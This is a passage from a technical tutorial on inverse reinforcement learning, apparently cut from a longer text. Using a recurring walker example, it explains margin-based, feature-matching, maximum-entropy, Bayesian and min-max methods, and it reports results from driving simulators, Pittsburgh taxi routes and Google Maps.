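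With $k = 0.5$, the controller is optimal for $q = 0.5$. If the total future cost from $x$ is $x^2$, the best action minimises $0.5x^2 + u^2 + (x+u)^2$. This gives $u = -0.5x$ and a minimum of $x^2$, which matches the assumed future cost. With $k = 1.5$, the controller overshoots, and $x$ becomes $-0.5x$. The deviation shrinks just as fast as before, but each correction is three times as large, so no cost of this form makes the controller optimal.

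Kalman answered the question for linear systems with quadratic costs and one control variable. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit Boyd and colleagues with answering it for the general linear-quadratic case in 1994.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* has a finite number of states, a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state, and an expert whose whole policy the learner knows. Number the actions in each state so that the expert always takes action 1. Let $P_1$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and $P_a$ the matrix under action $a$. The Bellman equation for the expert's policy is $V = R + \gamma P_1 V$, so

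$$V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R$$

The policy is optimal if and only if no other action in any state would lead to something better. The immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same whatever the expert does in $s$, so it cancels, and only the next states matter. The requirement is $P_1 V \ge P_a V$ in every state, or

$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Because the learner knows everything to the left of $R$, the condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and alternative action.

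The walker's reward has two unknown weights instead of one number per state, but the same reasoning applies. If the walker always takes the road, then $-3w_1 \ge -w_1 - w_2$, which simplifies to

$$w_2 \ge 2w_1$$

This is everything the behaviour implies. The true weights of 1 and 3.39 satisfy it, but so do 1 and 1,000, and so do −1 and 0, which describe a walker who enjoys every step and doesn't mind mud.

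The weights 0 and 0 also fit. Under a reward of zero, every policy earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends. For some policies, only a constant state-based reward fits. Suppose an expert moves back and forth between two rooms when it could stay in either. Moving is optimal in both rooms only if each room is worth at least as much as the other, so their rewards must be equal.

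### Why the learner needs a margin

Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward that makes the expert's action clearly better than the next best one. With $V = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}R$ as before, they maximise

$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne 1}\big[(P_1V)(s) - (P_aV)(s)\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. The first term is the margin. The limit $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling every reward would double the margin. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

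The margin breaks ties, but it isn't evidence about what the expert wants. For the walker, the margin is $w_2 - 2w_1$. If both weights must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, the solution is $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, which describes a walker who cares only about mud. If the weights can be as low as −1, the solution is $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 1$, which describes a walker who also likes walking. Both rewards reproduce the behaviour. But when the field dries out, the two routes are equally good under the first reward and the road is better under the second, while the field is better under the true weights.

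A margin protects against errors in the transition probabilities, which the learner often has to estimate. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require every inequality to hold with a margin of at least 1, which also rules out the zero reward, and choose the smallest reward that meets this requirement. They prove that the expert's policy stays optimal under the true probabilities if the errors in the inequalities' estimated coefficients are at most half of the best achievable margin (measured for rewards whose absolute values add up to 1). If the expert's action can only tie with another, even a tiny error may reverse the comparison, and no finite amount of data can give the same guarantee.

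### The feasible reward set

Another approach is to describe every reward that fits instead of choosing one. For rewards that depend on both state and action, there is an explicit formula. A reward makes the expert's policy $\pi_E$ optimal if and only if, for some function $V$ and some non-negative penalties $A$,

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0\}$$

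The last factor is 1 for actions the expert never takes and 0 for the others. Moving the expected next value to the left side shows why the formula works. The action value $r + \gamma\sum P V$ then equals $V(s)$ for every action the expert takes, and is at most $V(s)$ for every other action. This is the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, with $V$ as the optimal value function.

For the walker, $V$ is −3 at the gate, −2 at the first point on the road and 0 at home. The formula gives a reward of $-3 - (-2) = -1$ for setting off along the road. For the field it gives $-3 - 0 - A$, which is the true −4.39 if $A = 1.39$. But $V = 0$ everywhere and $A = 1$ is also allowed, and then the reward is 0 along the road and −1 for the field. Changing $V$ while leaving $A$ alone is potential shaping. The formula also gives a useful reward for the expert with two rooms, 0 for moving and −1 for staying.

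*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the formula to tasks with a fixed horizon. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it matters which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. An optimal expert takes an action only if nothing is better. If a walker takes the road 80% of the time and the field 20%, the two routes must be equally good, so $w_2 = 2w_1$ exactly. One trip across the field in a thousand would imply the same thing, but that trip may have been a mistake, so it is weak evidence for an exact equality.

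When the form of the reward is restricted, a small change in the transition probabilities can greatly change the set of rewards that explain the behaviour. In an example by Metelli and colleagues, the expert's action leads to the first of two states with probability just above one half. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert must prefer the first state. A learner that estimates this probability as just below one half infers the opposite preference.

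*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set geometrically. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$ over all pairs, so a reward is feasible if no other policy's occupancy measure gives a larger sum. These inequalities are again linear in the reward. Someone still has to choose one reward from the set before a robot can act on it. A margin tends to select an extreme point, as it did for the walker, while *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes a central point.

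### Apprenticeship learning

A learner that only wants to perform as well as the expert can avoid the choice. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the weights $w$ are not. Linear rewards are still a standard assumption in the theory, and Villin and colleagues adopted it in 2026. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of the features along its episodes:

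$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

Because the reward is linear, the expected return is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights. If they are only close, with $\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \epsilon$, then for any weights with length $\|w\| \le 1$ the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

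The bound holds for all such weights at once, so it holds for the true ones, even if the learner never finds them. It doesn't require the expert to be optimal either.

To find a policy that matches, the learner uses a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
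3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies by picking one at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout. With the right probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies and choose one.

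The walker who uses the road 80% of the time averages $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ steps and 0.2 units of mud per trip. Suppose the learner starts with the policy of always taking the road, which has 3 steps and no mud. The expert averages 0.4 fewer steps and 0.2 more units of mud, so the weights that most favour the expert over this policy are proportional to −0.4 per step and +0.2 per unit of mud. Under that reward, the field is the better route. The learner adds the field policy to its collection, finds that an 80:20 mixture of road and field matches the expert exactly, and stops.

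The only reward the learner inferred favours walking through mud. Yet under the true weights, the mixture has a return of $-2.6 - 0.2 \times 3.39 \approx -3.28$, exactly the same as the expert's. Always taking the road would return −3, so the learner has also copied the expert's mistakes.

Inferring a linear reward depends on having the right features. If the true reward is only approximately linear in them, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. Leaving out a feature can be worse. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) shows that an expert who is optimal given all the features may look suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. To a learner that counts steps but can't see mud, the walker's average of 2.6 steps looks suboptimal, because a walker who disliked steps would always take the minimum of 1 and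 one who liked them would always take the maximum of 3.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features $k$, the discount and $\epsilon$. The number of demonstrations that suffices is also independent of the number of states:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 10 features and a discount of 0.9, this formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's return (which is at most 10) with 95% confidence. In practice, far fewer were enough.

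### Grids, driving styles and a helicopter

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Most regions had a reward of zero, and 30% of attempted moves went in a random direction. After a few demonstrations, the learner performed almost as well as the expert. A method that copied the expert's recorded action in each cell, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations to do as well. Two other copying methods, which used the same action probabilities throughout a region, never reached the expert's level.

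The setup of the comparison favours inferring a reward. The learner knew the transition probabilities, and its 64 features could represent the true reward exactly. None of the copying methods could generalise sensibly from one cell to its neighbours, as a neural network might. The grid still shows how much a learner can gain when the reward is much simpler than the policy.

The second test used a simulated motorway, where the learner's car drove faster than all the others and could change lanes or leave the road. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds of the loop, a person picked a policy from the collection. The table gives the share of time spent in collisions.

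| Style | Expert | Learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two experts collided equally often, but one was aiming at the cars and the other didn't care whether it hit them. The inferred weights reflect this difference. In the final row, nearly all the weight is on lane position, with +0.81 for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights, so this is no more than encouraging. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so the results could not include the loss in value.

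IRL became widely known through its use in helicopter flight. The helicopter was real, so the inferred reward had to work outside a simulator. Arora and Doshi also list boat sailing among the early applications.

### Maximum-margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a single reward function that a route planner could use on new terrain. They applied their method to outdoor mobile robots. A designer can often see the right route for such a robot but struggles to assign rewards to grass, slopes or trees.

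Their method asks for a larger margin over routes that differ more from the demonstration. For every policy $\pi$, it requires

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) + L(\pi) - \xi$$

where $L(\pi)$ measures how far the policy departs from the expert's, for instance by counting the places it visits that the expert did not. A route that differs at one point has to be worse by 1, and a route that differs at ten points has to be worse by 10. The slack $\xi \ge 0$ allows for an expert who isn't quite optimal, and the method minimises a combination of the slack and the size of the weights.

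There are too many policies to check one by one, so the planner adds $L$ to the current reward and looks for the best route, which is the one that violates the requirement most. The learner then shifts the weights towards the features of the expert's route and away from those of the planner's route, and repeats. Each step solves one forward problem. The demonstrations can come from different maps, as long as the same weights apply to all of them. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method with boosting, which builds a complicated function out of many simple ones.

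### Doing better than the expert

Matching the expert's features guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the expert, but also prevents it from doing much better. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removes this limit by assuming it is known whether each feature is good or bad. If every feature is defined so that more of it is better, the weights are non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1.

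The learner plays a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the weights to make it look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over mixtures of policies. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights the learner could solve the forward problem and do at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem it doesn't matter which player commits first. If $v^*$ is positive, the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

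Suppose the walker gets lost in the field and takes 4 steps through 1 unit of mud. The road has 3 steps and no mud, which is better by 1 on both counts, so $v^* = 1$ and the learner takes the road, whereas matching features would mean getting lost too. If the walker instead takes the road 80% of the time, the game gives no improvement over the walker. Using the road more often means more steps, and using it less often means more mud. Since the learner doesn't know which matters more, the safest policy is the walker's own mixture, and $v^* = 0$.

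The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it solves the forward problem, then lowers the weights of all the features, most for those on which the resulting policy did best. This gives the features on which that policy did worst more relative weight in the next round. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k \ln k$, so with 100 features the algorithm needs roughly 100 times fewer rounds, ignoring constants.

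Syed and Schapire compared their game-theoretic algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching in a similar driving simulator. One expert drove at top speed without regard for collisions and had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while the game-theoretic learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching copied its 2.23 collisions per second, but the game-theoretic learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

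With no demonstrations, the algorithm also drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Its good driving after seeing the bad expert therefore came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the designer isn't sure about the sign of a feature, Syed and Schapire advise including the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to 0, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

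## Maximum-entropy and Bayesian inference of rewards

Real experts are inconsistent, and methods that assume optimal behaviour use very little of the information in that inconsistency. Under that assumption, the walker's 80/20 split between road and field implies only that the two routes are equally good, and a 20/80 split would imply the same. Maximum-margin planning allows for mistakes through its slack, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that it has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

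Matching the expert's feature expectations works for inconsistent experts, but more than one policy can match them. Suppose the walker can also use a lane with two steps and half a unit of mud, and still averages 2.6 steps and 0.2 units of mud per trip. A learner can match those averages with 80% road and 20% field, with 60% road and 40% lane, or with many mixtures of all three. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with a probability model in which better routes are more likely but none is certain.

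### The maximum-entropy distribution

When transitions are deterministic, an episode is simply a path $\tau$ through the states. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the path's feature totals and $\mu_E$ the expert's average totals. Among all the distributions over paths that match the expert, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy:

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

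Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Maximising it avoids favouring any path for reasons that the features don't supply. To solve the problem, give each feature a Lagrange multiplier $w_i$ and set the derivative for each path to zero. The result is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau}\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. For the walker with three routes, the distribution that matches the averages is 68% road, 24% lane and 8% field.

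This is the soft-optimal policy from the forward problem, with $\beta = 1$. The policy gives each action the probability $\exp(Q - V)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every intermediate value and leaves $\exp(\text{return} - V(\text{start}))$, so $\log Z$ is the soft value of the starting state.

The learner finds the weights by maximum likelihood. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

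$$\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)$$

where $\mu(\pi_w)$ is the feature expectations of the soft-optimal policy for the current weights. If that policy goes through more mud than the expert, the penalty on mud rises. The log-likelihood has no local maxima to get stuck in, and at its maximum the features match. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, so the learner earns as much as the expert under any reward that is linear in the features. It also ends up with a single policy instead of a mixture.

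A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm makes two passes over the states. The backward pass computes soft values from the destination outwards, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Each gradient step therefore requires solving a complete forward problem.

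Loops can make the sum over paths infinite, even if every step has a negative reward. Suppose a walker at the gate can go round either of two blocks and return, with a reward of $-0.5$ for each loop. There are $2^k$ ways to make $k$ loops, each with weight $e^{-0.5k}$, so their total weight is $(2e^{-0.5})^k \approx 1.21^k$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases.

### What an 80/20 choice reveals

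For the original two routes, the model makes the log-odds of taking the road equal to the difference in returns:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{road})}{P(\text{field})} = -3w_1 - (-w_1 - w_2) = w_2 - 2w_1$$

A walker who takes the road 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so maximum likelihood gives

$$w_2 - 2w_1 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The opposite habit would give −1.39, so the model now distinguishes the two walkers. But the behaviour determines only this equation, not the individual weights. The true weights of 1 and 3.39 satisfy it, and so do 0 and 1.39, or 10 and 21.39. The number 1.39 also depends on assuming $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$ it would be 13.9, because a higher $\beta$ makes choices more random for given preferences, so the walker would need stronger preferences to show the same 80/20 split.

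Which solution the learner finds depends on where it starts. If both weights start at 0, the model's walker chooses each route half the time and averages 2 steps and 0.5 units of mud. The expert takes more steps and meets less mud, so the first update makes steps attractive and mud unattractive. Later updates all point in the same direction, and the learner ends with $w_1 \approx -0.55$ and $w_2 \approx 0.28$. These weights describe a walker who enjoys walking, and they reproduce the 80/20 split exactly. If the field dries out, they predict that the walker will still take the road 75% of the time, while the true weights predict 12%.

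### Random transitions

When transitions are random, the expert chooses actions but not their outcomes. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues approximated this case by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and the approximation can be very inaccurate when that is false.

Suppose the walker can take the road, with a return of −3, or cross a frozen pond. Half the time the ice holds and the return is 0. Otherwise the walker falls in and the return is −10. The pond's average return is −5, so a sensible walker would usually avoid it. But the approximation averages the exponentials of the returns. The pond gets a weight of $0.5e^0 + 0.5e^{-10} \approx 0.5$ and the road gets $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so the model predicts that the walker will cross the pond 91% of the time, as if the walker could choose whether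 the ice holds.

In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy. This adds up the entropy of each action given only what the expert knows when choosing it, and leaves out the randomness of the transitions. Writing $H(\pi)$ for the causal entropy, the problem is to maximise $\beta H(\pi)$ while matching the expert's features. With Lagrange multipliers $w$, it becomes

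$$\min_w \max_\pi\; \Big[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) + \beta H(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\Big]$$

For fixed weights, the inner maximisation is the forward problem with a bonus for randomness, so the soft-optimal policy solves it. That policy uses the pond's average return of −5 and crosses 12% of the time. The outer minimisation finds the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score. Its gradient is $\mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E$, so gradient descent gives the same update as before. Replacing $w\cdot\phi$ with any reward function $r$ gives the general problem, known as min-max IRL.

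### Bayesian inference

Maximum likelihood returns one reward even when the data fit many equally well. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, from 2007, starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it using the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Take three possible walkers, equally likely at first, and suppose that 8 of 10 observed trips are by road.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Predicted share by road | Probability after 10 trips | Predicted share by road if the field dries |
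|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3.39) | 80% | 49.9% | 12% |
| (0, 1.39) | 80% | 49.9% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 27% | 0.1% | 12% |

The trips practically rule out the third walker, but no number of such trips could separate the first two, so the posterior distribution keeps both. For the dry field, it predicts that the walker will take the road 31% of the time, an average over the remaining possibilities. It also indicates what to observe next, since a few trips across a dry field would help tell the first two walkers apart. Villin and colleagues' active method, described earlier, relies on this kind of uncertainty.

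A prior also helps when the data are one-sided. If all 10 trips are by road, the likelihood keeps rising as $w_2 - 2w_1$ grows, so no finite weights maximise it. A suitable prior keeps the estimate finite. But the prior's influence never disappears in directions where the behaviour carries no information.

There are usually too many rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Checking a new reward again requires solving a forward problem, to find the reward's optimal action values. In 2011 Choi and Kim replaced the sampling with a search for the single most probable reward, which loses the main advantage of the posterior, that it shows how uncertain the inferred reward is.

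Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert also differs from the maximum-entropy one. They make each action's probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour from then on. The two models give the same probabilities at the gate, but they differ if the field path forks into two equally muddy tracks. The maximum-entropy model counts these as two routes, so the weights are 4:1:1 and the road's share falls from 80% to 67%. In the action-based model, the field is still worth −4.39, so the road's share stays at 80%.

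Ziebart and colleagues criticise the action-based model because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. In their example, three equally good routes get 50%, 25% and 25% because two of them begin with the same action. However, if those two routes run side by side, a traveller might well regard them as one option. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of travel models, describes several corrections that transport researchers use for overlapping routes. The right treatment depends on how people perceive the alternatives, which cannot be determined from either model.

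### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived these equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust modelled when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. In his approach, now called dynamic discrete choice, the decision-maker always picks the best action. The reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the observer doesn't.

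If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability that a given action has the highest total is exactly the soft-optimal probability, and the expected highest total is the soft value, up to a constant. Tran and colleagues show that recursive logit, a widely used model of route choice, is also a special case. In that model, travellers choose one road segment after another until they reach their destination.

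The same equations can imply different things about what the person wants. If the walker's trips across the field are mistakes, a robot acting for the walker should always take the road. If the walker crosses the field on days when there is a train to catch, those trips are the right choice, and the robot needs information about the trains.

Economists also make the choice among equivalent rewards explicit. The usual approach, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), is to fix the reward of one action in each state, often that of doing nothing. With enough data on the behaviour and the transitions, this determines all the other rewards. The paper's method first estimates the policy by ordinary classification, then solves a linear Bellman equation to find the rewards. The walker's behaviour determines only the relation between the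 two weights, but assuming a reward of −1 for each step gives $w_2 = 3.39$.

The same paper points out that $\log\pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own policy, always fits as a reward if the policy gives every action some probability. For the walker, this reward is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for setting off along the road, $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for the field, and 0 for the remaining moves. The difference between road and field is 1.39, as it should be. As long as the transitions and the discount stay the same, this reward ranks all policies as the true one does. But it has no separate term for mud, so a learner that uses it will still take the road 80% of the time after the field dries out.

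### When IRL and cloning are the same problem

A learner can get $\log\pi$ by cloning, which suggests that IRL and cloning are closely related. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out the exact relationship in May 2026, for tasks with a fixed horizon and no discounting. Their argument starts from the formula for the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$ of a reward $r$:

$$\beta\log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t] - V(s_t)$$

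Now add this up over a demonstration. If each expected next value equalled the actual one, the values would cancel in pairs and leave only the first. To account for the difference, let

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$$

This is the expert's luck at step $t$, or how much better the next state turned out than expected. Let $\delta_0$ be the same quantity for the starting state, and let $J^*(r)$ be the best achievable score, including the bonus for randomness. Changing the signs gives

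$$\underbrace{-\beta\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{cloning loss, times } \beta} \;=\; \underbrace{J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{IRL loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t\delta_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

Cloning minimises the left side, and min-max IRL minimises the first term on the right. For a trip along the road with the true weights and $\beta = 1$, the cloning loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. The IRL loss is also $-2.78 - (-3) = 0.22$, and the luck term is zero.

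Two results follow. First, for any class of policies that give every action some probability, each policy $\pi$ can be assigned the reward $r = \beta\log\pi$. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the soft value of every state is 0. Luck is a difference between values, so it is also 0. Min-max IRL over these rewards is then the same problem as cloning over the policies, with any amount of data and even with random transitions.

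Second, for any class of rewards, min-max IRL agrees with maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards when data is unlimited, because chance variation in the demonstrations averages out. With limited data, the two methods agree if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Otherwise, chance variation can make their results differ.

The pond example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 2 of 10 demonstrated trips cross the pond, and the only unknown is the penalty $c$ for falling in. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices and finds the $c$ for which the walker crosses 20% of the time. Min-max IRL instead finds the $c$ for which the walker's expected number of falls matches the average in the demonstrations.

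| Falls in the two crossings | Cost by maximum likelihood | Cost by min-max IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.77 | infinite |
| 1 | 8.77 | 8.77 |
| 2 | 8.77 | 6.81 |

If the ice happens to hold both times, the data contain no falls for min-max IRL to match, so it infers that the walker would never risk one. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that this kind of noise wastes data. But with random transitions, the maximum-likelihood loss, unlike the min-max loss, is not always convex, so a search can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both efficient to run and statistically optimal in this setting.

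The equivalence means that inferring a reward has no advantage in itself. If IRL does better than cloning, the improvement must have another source, possibly the class of rewards. A few reward weights may describe an expert whose policy is hard to write down directly, as when a driver's route depends on the whole road map. Cloning is the better choice when the expert's policy is simple but not soft-optimal for any reward in the class.

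Another is knowledge of the transitions, which the learner needs to turn a reward into a policy, or practice in the environment, which can take its place. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the errors of a cloned policy can grow exponentially with the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max IRL avoids this if the true reward belongs to the class. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the expert's return from $n$ demonstrations. The learner's loss compared with the expert is then at most

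$$2\Delta_n + \beta\Delta_H$$

where $\Delta_H$ is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. The learner can work out where its own policy leads, so it can match the expert's totals over the whole episode instead of one action at a time.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to predict drivers' routes. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. Each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments was a state. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and the same weights applied to trips to every destination. To save time, the learner considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

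After cleaning the data, the researchers trained on 20% of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method received the start and destination and predicted the route.

| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

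The maximum-entropy model's lead over the action-based model was statistically significant but small. It also typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. The comparison shows that a probabilistic expert model helps IRL, but not whether IRL beats cloning, because it didn't include a cloned policy.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same ideas to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. Training used 110 million demonstrated routes and the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. To make this possible, the researchers divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn.

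Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), uses the soft-optimal policy for the first $H$ steps away from the demonstrated route and an ordinary shortest-path search after that. It reduces to maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited, the action-based model when $H = 1$, and maximum-margin planning when $H = 0$. RHIP was most accurate with $H = 10$, where it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

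The researchers compared the methods in nine urban areas. The table gives the share of trips where the predicted route exactly matched the traveller's. The linear reward used features of the road, while the large reward combined a neural network with an adjustable number for each road segment.

| Method | Driving, linear reward | Driving, large reward | Two-wheelers, linear reward | Two-wheelers, large reward |
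|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Action-based model | 45.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 55.6% |

Google's existing route costs, with hand-tuned penalties, scored 42.7% for driving and 44.8% for two-wheelers. Changing the class of rewards made much more difference than changing the algorithm, as expected from the equivalence with maximum likelihood. With the large reward, RHIP led the next-best method by only about 0.2 percentage points, which the paper calls significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.122).

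In the worldwide test, which covered only driving, RHIP matched 49.6% of routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs, a relative improvement of about 16%. The often-quoted 24% improvement is for two-wheelers in the nine urban areas, because two-wheeler data were not available worldwide. Neither figure compares RHIP with cloning.

In Google Maps, learning a reward was more practical than learning a table-based policy because each destination defines a slightly different task. The policy would need separate entries for every destination, while one reward serves them all. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google computes the reward of every road segment in advance and then uses a fast search to answer each request. He also reports that the system did well in live tests with users, but gives no figures.

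Many of the large reward's 360 million parameters apply to just one road segment. In Nottingham, the existing system avoided a road because a gate made it look private, but the gate was almost never closed and drivers used the road. The learned reward corrected this mistake, but the correction carries no information about a new road. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues cite the Google Maps work as an example of learning rewards on a large network, but they find still limited evidence on whether learned rewards transfer between networks or predict how travellers respond to real changes.

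## Neural reward functions and adversarial imitation

Google's researchers could use a neural network in their reward because they had a complete road map, which let them solve the forward problem for any set of rewards. A robot arm has no such map, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them, and solving a single forward problem may take many hours of practice.

In other respects, a neural reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ fits easily into maximum-entropy IRL. The network works directly on joint angles or similar measurements, so nobody has to choose features, and the gradient of the log-likelihood keeps its form:

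$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

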